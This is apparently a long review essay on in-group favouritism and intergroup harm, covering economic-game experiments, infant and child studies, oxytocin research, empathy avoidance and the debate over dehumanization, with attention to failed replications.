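People may give more to insiders than to outsiders out of extra kindness to insiders or ill will towards outsiders. Comparing gifts to each group with gifts to people whose group is unknown helps to separate the two explanations. The Hokkaido students gave outsiders about as much as they gave people of unknown group. Those who gave more to insiders also tended to give more to outsiders, though among men this link was negligible when both players knew each other's group. Balliet and colleagues, across many experiments, and Romano and colleagues, in 42 countries, likewise found that the bias comes from favouring insiders.

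These games are poor at detecting hostility, though, because the worst a player can do is give nothing. An older game, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, does allow harm, but players can help their own group only by hurting the other. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv added a way for players to help their own group without harming the other.

De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden (2015) describe the rules of Halevy's game in *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals*. Two groups of three play, and each person starts with €10. A player can keep each euro or put it into one of two pools. A euro in the within-group pool pays €0.50 to every member of the player's group, including the player. A euro in the between-group pool does the same and also takes €0.50 from each member of the other group.

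Either contribution costs the player €0.50 after her own share, and gives her two partners €1 between them. In the earlier formula, the changes in u are:

Within-group pool: −0.5 + α

Between-group pool: −0.5 + α − 1.5γ

A woman with α = 0.9 and γ = 0.2 contributes to the between-group pool if it is the only one available, because contributing is worth −0.5 + 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.1 to her. She harms three people she wishes well because she has no other way to help her own group. If the within-group pool is also available, she switches to it, because it is worth +0.4. Someone with γ = 0 is indifferent between the pools, and only someone with a negative γ prefers the between-group pool.

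Halevy and his colleagues found that most people who contributed chose the harmless pool. When De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden ran the game with 95 students in Amsterdam, the average player put €4.30 into the harmless pool and €2.11 into the harmful one. Players also gave more to the harmless pool in more than 20 experiments in the United States, Europe and the Middle East, according to De Dreu and Fariña's review. Contributions to the harmful pool vary more.

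One possibility is that some people simply like hurting outsiders. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, offer the best evidence for this. They suspected that players in Halevy's game held back because the other group could hit them too, so they designed a version in which the victims had no way to respond. Players in Lausanne formed groups of three and received 30 units in each of six rounds. Those in the attacking groups could keep their units or invest them in three projects:

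| Project | Net cost to the player per unit | Gain to each of two partners | Loss to the victim group | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | About 9 |
| B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | About 5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | About 1 |

Projects A and B benefit the player's own group equally, so players could help their group just as much by investing only in A. Project C helps nobody. Yet B and C together received between 30% and 40% of what players invested.

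Someone who gave outsiders no weight might pick between A and B at random, so Cacault and colleagues asked the players to explain their choices. Of the 33 who had used B, 12 wrote that they wanted to harm the other group while benefiting their own, and another 5 wrote that they simply wanted to harm it. Of the 18 who had used C, 11 said they wanted to harm the other group.

Some of these answers may describe what a project does rather than why the player chose it. Only 48 people could attack, and they saw their partners' investments after every round, so one aggressive player could have influenced two others. Listing a harmful option may also tempt people to try it. Even so, the use of C is hard to explain without some spite or curiosity, since B did the same damage at a third of the cost. Players rarely used C, putting about 1 unit in 30 into it.

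A second explanation for the harm is fear. In *Parochial reciprocity*, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023) studied 973 members of real groups who could pay to benefit their own group and, at no extra cost, harm the other group as well. The researchers measured how much each person valued both groups and what they expected the other group to do, and varied whether the other group posed a threat.

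People who cared more about their in-group were no more likely to harm outsiders. People who expected an attack on their group were more likely to harm outsiders, but only when the other group actually posed a threat. Columbus and colleagues call this parochial reciprocity, which means retaliating against actual or expected harm to one's own group.

Fear can't explain the results in Lausanne, where the victims were powerless. But the study by Columbus and colleagues was much larger and used groups that meant something to their members, so it is probably the better guide to conflicts outside the laboratory. De Dreu and Fariña's review describes other experiments in which people struck first mainly out of fear, and in which a greater threat from the out-group led to more harm.

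The review also covers games in which one group can attack another and keep the spoils, a less defensive kind of aggression. People paid to join these attacks, and they attacked harder when the money they held back might be randomly destroyed. People can make such attacks without hating the victims, as long as they give little weight to the victims' welfare.

### Measuring parochialism on its own

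Most of these experiments infer how people feel about groups from choices that also affect their own payment, which makes selfish people look impartial. Böhm and colleagues therefore measured altruism and parochialism separately. Each participant first divided money between themselves and another person, usually an insider, and then between an insider and an outsider while their own payment stayed fixed.

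The second set of choices sorts people into four categories: universalists; weakly parochial people, who favour the insider; strongly parochial people, who deliberately leave the outsider worse off; and "xenial" people, who favour the outsider.

Five studies with 1,121 people produced 2,156 pairs of measurements, since some participants completed the choices more than once. The four most common combinations were:

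| | Universalist | Weakly parochial |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 43% | 14% |
| Selfish | 8% | 29% |

About half of the measurements were universalist and 43% were weakly parochial. Strong parochialism and all other combinations together made up about 6%. Böhm and colleagues would have found different shares if they had recruited a different mix of groups.

Altruists were mostly universalists, while selfish people were mostly parochial, the opposite of what one would expect if altruism and parochialism naturally went together. This seems to contradict the study of 20 countries, where generous people discriminated more between insiders and outsiders than selfish people did. The results probably differ because of whose money was at stake. Dividing other people's money costs a selfish person nothing, so his preference for his own group shows.

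The first study checked that the measure was stable. German students of engineering and business divided money between members of the two faculties, and 80% fell into the same category of parochialism two weeks later.

The second study included 193 fans of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, two German football clubs with a fierce local rivalry. The fans played the older game, in which they could help fellow supporters only by taking money from the rivals. Both altruism and parochialism predicted how much a fan contributed, so a fan who paid to hurt the other side might have been hostile to it or just very generous to his own.

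In the third study, 425 American Democrats and Republicans played Halevy's game, which has a harmless pool and a harmful one. Altruistic people who were less parochial put the most into the harmless pool, while those who were more parochial put more into the harmful one. Altruism and parochialism explained 21% of the variation in harmless contributions but, even with age and gender added, only 4% of the variation in harmful ones. People's feelings about the two groups evidently explain little of the harm, which fits the finding by Columbus and colleagues that expectations of attack matter. Altruism predicted slightly higher harmful contributions in this study, whereas Columbus and colleagues found no such link. In their game, however, harming outsiders was a separate choice that brought the in-group no extra benefit.

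The last two studies tested whether conflict makes people more altruistic and more parochial. For the fourth study, the researchers visited the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia whose members take part in deadly cattle raids across the border with Kenya. They compared 61 men living near the border with 50 living several days' walk away. In the previous six months, 54% of the border men had taken part in a battle or raid, compared with 16% of the others.

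The border men were more generous to other Nyangatom than men in the interior were, but no more parochial. In both places nearly everyone favoured a Nyangatom over a member of a hostile neighbouring group, and 100 of the 111 men were weakly parochial. Men in the interior may have felt the conflict just as strongly even though they rarely fought in it. The comparison can't show that fighting made the border men more generous, since men who were already generous to their own side may have been more willing to fight.

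In the fifth study, 236 Americans rated the conflict between five pairs of groups: men and women, meat-eaters and people who eat no meat, Republicans and Democrats, Christians and Muslims, and supporters and opponents of abortion rights. Each then divided money between members of the two groups they saw as most in conflict, and did the same for the two they saw as least in conflict. The same person was slightly more parochial when the conflict seemed greater (d = 0.14), but their generosity to insiders did not change.

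Böhm and colleagues had not expected the same person's parochialism to vary from one group division to another. This variation does not fit Choi and Bowles's model, where each person is either parochial or tolerant. A single γ for "the out-group" is also too crude, because people seem to have several. A person who is nearly impartial between meat-eaters and vegetarians may be far from impartial between opposing sides on abortion.

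### Perceived need in two Colombian communities

Apparent group loyalty can also come from a belief about who is poor. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, studied two Colombian communities, one coastal and one inland, where Afrocolombians live alongside the Emberá, an indigenous people. They showed each participant photographs of nearly every adult in the community and had them play three games with real money. In the first, participants could give coins to anyone, including themselves. In the second, a coin lay on each photograph, and participants could take it or leave it for that person. In the third, they could pay 1,000 pesos to destroy 4,000 pesos of someone else's earnings.

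In the first game, both ethnic groups gave more to their own members in both communities. In the third game, most people destroyed nothing, and ethnicity did not clearly affect whom the others targeted. The communities differed only in the second game. Inland, people of both groups took more often from outsiders. On the coast, the Emberá did so too, but Afrocolombians left coins for the Emberá more often than for one another.

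Players in both places described the same rule of taking coins from people who could afford to lose them and leaving coins for people who needed them. On the coast, everyone agreed that the Emberá were poorer. Once Ross and Pisor accounted for recipients' wealth, food supply and other personal characteristics, the coastal Afrocolombians no longer favoured the Emberá, which suggests they had been responding to need.

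In both communities, Afrocolombian households owned about 3.7 times as much on average as Emberá households. But many inland Afrocolombians thought the local Emberá were doing well, because they judged them by a more prosperous Emberá community on a nearby reserve. The Emberá complained that Afrocolombians refused to help them when they were hungry. Each group thought its own people were needier and kept its coins for them.

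Ross and Pisor rely partly on informal conversations for what inland Afrocolombians believed, and the two communities may differ in many other ways. Most of the favouritism in the games also remained after they accounted for wealth, hunger, kinship and marriage, so need does not explain all of it. It is also uncertain whether the mistaken belief came before the reluctance to share, since people who would rather not share with a group have a reason to think it prosperous. If the belief came first, correcting it might help the inland Emberá more than any appeal to care about outsiders, because their neighbours already accept that people in need should get help.

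## What is present in infancy and what is learned

The Bristol schoolboys who favoured fellow admirers of Klee had already spent years in families, school classes and teams, so their favouritism might have been learned or innate. Studies of younger children help to separate these explanations, but age alone can't settle the question. Newborns prefer to listen to their native language, but they learned its sound in the womb. An innate preference may also appear late, just as puberty begins a decade or more after birth without being taught. A preference can usefully be called innate if it develops in any ordinary upbringing, whatever the child is taught and whoever the child meets.

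### Familiar voices and faces

Babies respond differently to people who speak a familiar language. *The Relative Importance of Language in Guiding Social Preferences Through Development* reviews experiments in which six-month-olds looked longer at a woman who had spoken their own language than at a woman who had spoken a foreign language. Seven-month-olds preferred a tune that a native speaker had introduced. Infants also accept toys more readily from speakers of a familiar language, but they show no such preference for people of a familiar race.

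Infants tend to look longer at faces of the race they see most often. In 2006 Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues tested three-month-olds in Israel and Ethiopia. Babies who lived almost entirely among people of their own race preferred to look at faces of that race. Babies of Ethiopian families in Israel, who regularly saw both black and white adults, showed no preference. The preference depended on whom the babies had seen rather than on their own race.

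Whom a baby looks at or listens to is also weak evidence of whose welfare the baby cares about. Marno, Guellai and colleagues (2016), in *Infants' Selectively Pay Attention to the Information They Receive*, propose that babies attend to native speakers partly because those speakers probably share their culture and so make good teachers. A baby could prefer to learn from native speakers without caring more about their welfare than about other people's.

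### Helpers, harmers and a large replication

Puppet shows test concern for welfare more directly. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the ability to judge others by their behavior is innate.

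In 2013 Hamlin, Wynn and two colleagues tested whether infants' preference for a helper depends on who is helped. Each infant first chose between graham crackers and green beans. Two rabbit puppets then tasted both foods, and one shared the infant's taste and the other had the opposite taste. One of the rabbits then dropped a ball. Sometimes a dog puppet returned it, and sometimes another dog ran off with it. When the rabbit shared the infant's taste, all eight 14-month-olds reached for the dog that returned the ball. When the rabbit had the opposite taste, all eight reached for the dog that took it. Nine-month-olds showed the same pattern less strongly, with 75% choosing the dog that helped the similar rabbit and 81% choosing the dog that took the dissimilar rabbit's ball.

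A second experiment, with 128 infants, added a neutral puppet that had neither helped nor harmed anyone. Among 14-month-olds who had watched the dissimilar rabbit, 15 of 16 preferred the harmful dog to the neutral puppet, and 13 of 16 preferred the neutral puppet to the helpful dog. Nine-month-olds showed no such pattern.

If these results are right, they look more like hostility than neglect, but a milder reading is possible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Babies Prefer Individuals Who Harm Those That Aren’t Like Them* reports Hamlin's suggestion that infants may see the harmer as their enemy's enemy, and so as a friend. A baby who reasons this way wants allies who share its dislikes and need not enjoy the rabbit's loss. The infants also had to judge only one rabbit at a time, so they did not need to think of bean-lovers as a group.

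These results are uncertain because the simpler finding that infants prefer helpers has not held up well. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* points out that the original films also differed in whether the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top, so infants may have liked the character they associated with the bouncing. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to reproduce a related result in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped to open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on their procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

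The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant studies in many laboratories. For *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, of whom 567 gave usable data. About 49% of these preferred the helper, about what random choice would produce. A preference as strong as the one in 2007 would have been obvious in a sample of this size.

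This doesn't rule out every early preference for helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a 2026 study, used a version of the ball story and found that infants looked more at the helper. The ball story may produce a larger effect than the hill story, and looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. Hamlin's 2013 study also used the ball story, so the failure to replicate the hill result does not directly refute it. But Hamlin's study relied on reaching, and some of its most striking percentages come from groups of eight infants. In the second experiment, the researchers also excluded 28 of the 14-month-olds they tested, mostly because the infants fussed or would not choose. Until a large replication succeeds, the claim that babies like those who harm dissimilar others is weak support for any theory of human nature.

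### Sharing between the ages of three and eight

Older children can make choices that cost them something. Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in young children*, gave 229 children aged three to eight three choices about how to divide sweets with an absent partner. The partner came either from the child's own playschool or school or from a different one. One option always gave each child one sweet. The last column shows when a child who follows the earlier formula, with a weight of α on the partner's sweets, would choose it:

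| Game | Equal option (self, partner) | Other option (self, partner) | Formula favours the equal option if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | α > 0 |
| Envy | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | α < 0 |
| Sharing | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | α > 1 |

No single weight α can produce the equal choice in all three games, because the first requires a positive α and the second a negative one. A child who always chooses equality is following a rule about fairness, which is different from valuing the partner's welfare.

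The great majority of children aged three and four behaved selfishly. By seven and eight, most preferred divisions that removed inequality. Favouritism toward children from their own school emerged over the same years. *Does the Friendship Matter?*, a study of African children and adolescents, notes that boys showed a much stronger bias than girls in the envy game. It also cites later work by Fehr and other colleagues on 8- to 17-year-olds, which found that spite declined and altruism increased with age, while parochialism rose in the teenage years.

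Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach found it intriguing that altruism and parochialism both develop between the ages of three and eight, because this fits theories, like Choi and Bowles's, in which the two evolved together. School could explain the timing just as well, since children start school between those ages, and there adults tell them to share and they have classmates to share with. The timing also doesn't show that the generous children were the parochial ones. Among the adults Böhm and colleagues studied, altruists were mostly universalists.

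However, teaching children a rule is evidently not enough to make them follow it. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) found that even three-year-olds said they should share equally, but children did not do so until they were seven or eight. The younger children correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, so they had not overestimated their willpower.

Favouritism does not always grow with age. *At 4.5 but not 5.5 years, children favor kin* reports that 4.5-year-olds favoured relatives when the stakes were moderately high, but 5.5-year-olds did not.

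### Children's concern for animals

One boundary seems to become much sharper after childhood. Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. With one passenger in each boat, they chose as follows:

| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
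| Person or dog: save the person | 35% | 85% |
| Person or dog: save the dog | 28% | 8% |
| Person or pig: save the person | 57% | 93% |
| Person or pig: save the pig | 18% | 3% |

When Wilks and Caviola asked children and adults to choose between saving one person and saving 100 dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs and 61% of adults saved the person. Some children might just have preferred the larger number, but the pattern remained after the researchers excluded those who had saved ten plates instead of a person. Children and adults also gave similar ratings of how intelligent each species is and how much it can feel, so the children were not simply mistaken about what dogs are like. In a smaller study, participants said what a man who always does the right thing would do, and their answers were similar.

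In *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), children gave less weight to species than adults did, even when the person and the monkey they chose between were equally clever. Participants heard a story about magical snow that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. Saving the person scored −1, saving the monkey +1 and being unable to decide 0. When the person and the monkey were equally clever, adults averaged −0.62 in the United States and −0.60 in Spain, while children averaged −0.14 and −0.18. The difference between children and adults was no longer reliable when the choice was between one person and five monkeys.

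Wilks and Caviola think the strong adult preference for humans is probably an ideology that people absorb in adolescence, as they learn how society uses animals. In their data, children who regularly spent time with dogs valued them more, which suggests some learning, although this difference was not statistically significant in the smaller study. People in different cultures also disagree about which animals are fit to eat.

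But the children's scores did not change between five and nine, and neither study followed anyone through adolescence, so the evidence can't distinguish social learning from late maturation. The dilemmas also don't show whether children care more about dogs or less about unnamed strangers, because the choice depends only on how much they care about one relative to the other. An earlier study by Neldner and colleagues suggests that between four and ten, children come to care about a broader range of beings but also move animals from the centre of their concern toward its edge.

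### Oxytocin

Some researchers have investigated whether group favouritism has a biological basis in oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and parent-infant bonding. In a 2010 study, De Dreu and colleagues gave participants a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo before they played economic games, including Halevy's game with its harmless and harmful pools. Everett and colleagues, in a review that De Dreu co-wrote, report that across three experiments oxytocin increased trust and generosity within the group but did not increase hostility to outsiders. A follow-up found that it also made people more aggressive toward outsiders who posed a threat. De Dreu and his colleagues call this pattern "tend and defend".

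*Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), also by De Dreu and colleagues, went somewhat further, concluding that oxytocin promotes favouritism toward the in-group and, to a lesser extent, a lower regard for the out-group. In two of its experiments, participants could sacrifice one person, either an insider or an outsider, to save a larger number. A later review, *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, keeps only the claim about in-group favouritism. It holds that oxytocin raises α in the earlier formula and leaves γ unchanged. For example, Dutch participants who took oxytocin reported liking Dutch people more.

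Other experiments have found different effects. According to *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag*, one study found that oxytocin increased empathy for the pain of outsiders, and another found that it could increase cooperation with both groups when they were not competing. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* reports that the body's own oxytocin could remove the bias. Context may explain these differences, but a theory is hard to test if it allows a hormone to increase, reduce or erase favouritism depending on context.

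The wider literature on oxytocin has a poor replication record. Its most famous finding, from 2005, was that a nasal dose makes people more trusting. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that a review ten years later found six failed replications. The original study's senior author then joined a large preregistered replication, and in 2020 that team abandoned the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. Another study had found a very large effect on trust, measured by whether participants sealed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) tried twice to reproduce this effect and found none, though they could not exclude a small one.

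These failures concern trust in general, but the experiments on group favouritism used the same kind of nasal spray. Researchers dispute how much of a nasal dose reaches the brain. Some of it enters the blood and could act elsewhere in the body, so even a real change in behaviour would not show that oxytocin had acted on the brain circuits in question.

Even a perfect replication would not explain where group boundaries come from. A hormone might make a Dutch student warmer toward people he considers part of his group, but he had to learn who counts as Dutch.

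### Which groups count

The evidence suggests that children are ready early in life to distinguish familiar people from unfamiliar ones, and that by the early school years they tend to favour their own group. The groups themselves come from culture and circumstance, which determine what language a baby hears and what school a child attends, and probably help determine whether a pig counts as a companion or as food.

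To show that a preference for a particular group is innate, researchers would need to find that children favour that group even when they grow up among other people. The babies of Ethiopian families in Israel are evidence against such a preference. Natural selection for helping kin would not require it, since selection can work through cues such as growing up together.

Even the general readiness may not be innate. By six months a baby has spent thousands of hours with a handful of people who feed and comfort it, and it might develop the same preferences just by learning what is familiar and pleasant. Favouritism appears in nearly every country, but that is consistent with both explanations, since nearly every child starts life with a small circle of caregivers.

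## How sympathy for outsiders is weakened, and what dehumanization explains

Seeing someone in pain often moves people to help, but less so when that person belongs to a rival group. Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010), in *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, scanned football fans' brains as they watched a supporter of their own team or a rival team in pain. The fans could then reduce the other person's pain by enduring pain themselves.

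The anterior insula responds both to a person's own pain and to seeing others in pain. According to *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, the left anterior insula was more active when fans watched a fellow supporter suffer. The stronger this response, the more willing a fan was to share the pain of a fellow supporter rather than a rival. When a rival suffered, the right ventral striatum, an area that usually responds to reward, was more active instead.

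In a study reviewed in *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, Mina Cikara and colleagues found a similar reward response when fans of two rival baseball teams watched the other team fail. The fans with the strongest response also rated themselves as more likely to be aggressive towards a rival fan. People may underestimate how much they will enjoy a rival's failure. *Schadenfreude is higher in real-life situations compared to hypothetical scenarios* reports that people enjoy a rival football team's real defeats more than imagined ones.

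Sympathy for outsiders can also be weak when groups are not competing. The same review describes an experiment in which Chinese and white participants watched a needle or a cotton swab touch people's faces. In the anterior cingulate cortex, another region that responds to pain, the needle produced a stronger response than the swab only when the person being touched was of the participant's own race.

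Brain activity is an indirect measure of sympathy. In *Witnessing hateful people in pain modulates brain activity*, 19 Jewish men watched neo-Nazis and likeable people receive painful injections. The neo-Nazis' pain produced more activity than the likeable people's pain in reward regions, but also in the insula and other pain regions, so insula activity alone doesn't show sympathy. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* combined many scanning studies and found the extra response to insiders in the medial prefrontal cortex, which people use to think about other minds, rather than in the insula. It found no extra response to outsiders in the striatum. The most informative result of the football study is therefore the link between brain activity and what the fans were willing to endure.

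### Avoiding empathy

People have some control over whether they feel empathy. Daryl Cameron and colleagues offered participants two decks of cards with photographs of people. If participants chose from one deck, they had to describe the person's appearance, and if they chose from the other, they had to try to feel what the person felt. Nobody had to give money or help, yet participants tended to avoid the empathy deck and said that empathy was harder work.

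*Pandora's Box* summarises related studies, with 62 to 215 participants each, that added a third deck for compassion, meaning concern for the person without sharing their suffering. Most participants still preferred to remain objective. *Empathy at the Gates* argues from such results that empathy may be narrow because of what people stand to gain or lose from it, rather than because of empathy itself. For example, people are more willing to make the effort for relatives, and they avoid empathy when helping would be expensive.

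It is less certain that people avoid empathy because it takes effort. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, a 2026 study, 24 healthy participants rated feeling as more effortful than describing (3.23 against 2.35). But those who found it especially effortful were no more likely to avoid it (r = −0.09, where r runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no relationship). *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, also from 2026, found no reliable link either. Both samples were small. With 24 people, a correlation must be about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the studies could easily have missed a modest effect of effort.

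A person who avoids picturing a stranger's feelings, for whatever reason, may never find out how much they would have cared, because nothing triggers their sympathy. This possibility also matters in Steven Byrnes's account of why sympathy sometimes fails to arise.

### Four accounts of dehumanization

A more drastic explanation for weak sympathy is dehumanization, in which people see outsiders as less than fully human. Researchers disagree about what people deny to those they dehumanize. *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) reviews the main accounts.

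Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues informally asked people which attributes only humans have, and from the answers chose to study complex emotions such as pride, guilt and remorse. People typically attribute these emotions more strongly to their own group than to others. Leyens called this "infrahumanization", to distinguish it from the open contempt of genocidal propaganda.

In Nick Haslam's dual model of dehumanization, people liken others to animals when they see them as lacking civility, rationality or maturity, and to machines when they see them as lacking warmth or emotional depth. In one study, Italians saw Haitians as somewhat animal-like and Japanese people as somewhat machine-like, and these perceptions were associated with less willingness to help after earthquakes in Haiti and Japan, respectively.

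For Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske, dehumanization is a failure to think about another person's mind. Someone can fail to do this without believing that the other person has no mind. In 2006 they showed participants photographs of people from various social groups while scanning their brains. The medial prefrontal cortex was less active when participants looked at homeless people and drug addicts than when they looked at members of their own group. People also used fewer words for thoughts and feelings when they described a day in the life of a homeless person or drug addict.

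These three accounts rely on indirect measures, partly because researchers assumed that few people would openly call others less than human. In *The ascent of man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) asked people directly. Participants saw five silhouettes progressing from an ape to a modern human, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how "evolved" the average member of each group was. Americans rated Arabs and Muslims below Americans. The lower someone rated Arabs, the less they supported Arab immigration and the more they endorsed harming Arabs.

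Kteily and colleagues also found that this open dehumanization rose sharply after the Boston Marathon bombings and the attack in Woolwich, London, while subtler kinds did not. It strongly predicted support for torture and violent retaliation. Less powerful groups also dehumanize their opponents openly. Bruneau and Kteily (2017), in *The enemy as animal*, surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war and found extreme and comparable levels on both sides.

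People mean different things when they give a group a low rating on the silhouette scale. For *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, researchers asked Americans to explain their ratings. Some thought of illegal immigrants as less than human. Others expressed dislike or thought the immigrants deserved to suffer, and some had misunderstood the scale or made a mistake. *Salience Matters* reports that a group's ratings also depend on which other groups appear on the page.

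### Seeing the victim as human

Harriet Over doubts that many people really see outsiders as less than human. She argues that comparisons with animals are weak evidence of this, because people also compare themselves to animals. Propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Hateful propaganda also contains many accusations that make sense only against humans. A 1939 Nazi tract called Jews parasites and worms, but also swindlers and thieves.

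The philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom make the related argument that cruelty often depends on recognising that the victim has a human mind. Perpetrators humiliate their victims, force them to watch one another suffer and tell them that they deserve it. Nobody does this to vermin, and it would be pointless unless the victims could understand it.

Over adds that being seen as less human does not always lead to harm. Parents don't think babies are rational or refined, yet they look after them devotedly. She suggests that propagandists compare people to rats because the comparison conveys disease, danger and low status all at once. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023) supports this explanation with evidence that animal slurs led to harm by making their targets seem undesirable rather than less human.

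Haslam's traits have a similar problem. Nearly all of them are desirable, so people who deny that a group is warm or civilised might only be showing that they dislike it. In *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) first asked 30 people how far each of 60 traits applied to humans rather than other species, on a scale from −50 to +50. "Corrupt" scored 39.0 and "cultured" 38.3, so people think of vices as human too.

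Shortly before the 2019 election, 130 people in Britain rated supporters and opponents of Brexit on ten desirable human traits and ten undesirable ones. They attributed more of the desirable traits to their own side and more of the undesirable ones to the other side. Over all 20 traits, they rated the two sides about equally human. They still placed the other side lower on the ascent scale (d = 0.70), though the gap in how much they liked the two sides was far larger (d = 1.77). People can evidently place a group low on the scale without denying its members human traits.

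Brennan, Enock and Over (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, applied the same idea to crime. An earlier study, *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, had found that people who denied criminals human traits wanted harsher punishment, even when the analysis controlled for moral outrage and how much they liked the offender. Brennan and colleagues reproduced the basic link, finding that denying violent criminals traits such as refinement and rationality accounted for about 27% of the variation in how harshly people wanted to punish them, compared with about 15% for thieves.

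They then added human vices such as arrogance and bitterness. If denying a criminal's humanity led people to want harsher punishment, those who saw the criminal as arrogant should have wanted a milder one, since arrogance is a human trait. Instead, punishment depended on how desirable the traits were. Brennan and colleagues varied the description of the prisoner in experiments on parole decisions, and the results supported the same conclusion.

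Researchers who study dehumanization have disputed Over's critique. In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) accuse Over of attacking "an unrecognizable straw man" and ignoring much of the evidence. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) accept some of her points but think she exaggerates what the theory claims. They suggest treating humanity as a category with better and worse examples, just as a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. People could then regard someone as human but not as a very good example of a human.

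Evidence also suggests that open dehumanization is more than dislike. *Darker Demons of our Nature* (Kteily and Bruneau, 2017) reports that it predicts aggressive attitudes and behaviour even after accounting for dislike. For *Denying humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues scanned people's brains while they rated ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats. Their brains responded differently when they judged how evolved a group was than when they judged how much they disliked it. This shows that the two judgements differ, but it doesn't show that people who give a group a low rating literally believe it.

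Newer studies have not settled the dispute. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* (2025) found that children dehumanize peers who don't conform to gender norms. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children’s Evaluation* (2026) looked for the two subtle forms of dehumanization that Leyens and Haslam describe and found neither.

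### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

The critics' best examples are of people who want their victims to suffer. Dehumanization could still explain harm by people who have some other goal and don't much mind who gets hurt. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested this in five online experiments with Americans (*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*). They called harm "instrumental" when it serves another goal and "moral" when the person doing it thinks the victim deserves it. They defined dehumanization as failing to recognise another's capacity to think and feel, to keep it separate from insult.

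In a survey of 187 people, those who attributed less of a mind to sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more willing to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (r = −0.39). Attributing less of a mind to murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to approval for killing them (r = −0.01). In a second survey, approval of military drone strikes was higher among people who attributed less of a mind to the Iraqi civilians who would die (r = −0.34), but not among those who attributed less of a mind to terrorists.

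The third experiment asked 363 people to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he had recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half read that he was called John and was ambitious, imaginative, high-strung and insecure. The others read only that he was a man. Their average willingness, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

| Reason for breaking his thumb | "A man" | John |
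|---|---|---|
| Money | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| Punishment | 4.04 | 4.13 |

Personal details protected the man from people who wanted money but not from people who wanted to punish him, though the evidence for this difference was fairly weak (p = 0.086, above the usual cutoff of 0.05). Calling someone "a man" gives little information about him but doesn't deny that he has a mind, so the experiment may mostly have tested the effect of anonymity.

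Considering harming someone can also lead people to dehumanize them. When Rai and colleagues asked people to imagine pricking a stranger's finger for $10, participants rated how much of a mind the stranger had at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.46 among people who imagined no harm. Some dehumanization may therefore be an excuse for harm people are already considering. But when the stranger was evil and asleep, people who imagined punishing him attributed more of a mind to him than people who did not.

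Describing John in humanizing terms made no difference to people who wanted to punish him, so Over goes too far in citing this research as evidence that thinking about a target's mind increases moral violence. The experiments support her argument more modestly, by showing that recognising a mind did not protect someone whom people thought guilty.

Rai and colleagues suggest that when the Nazis compared Jews to rats, they may mainly have reduced the German public's sympathy rather than fueled the hatred of Nazi officials. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for dehumanization in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda published between 1927 and 1945. They collected 57,011 words about Jews from these pieces and counted words for feelings, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and for thought and intention, such as "plan".

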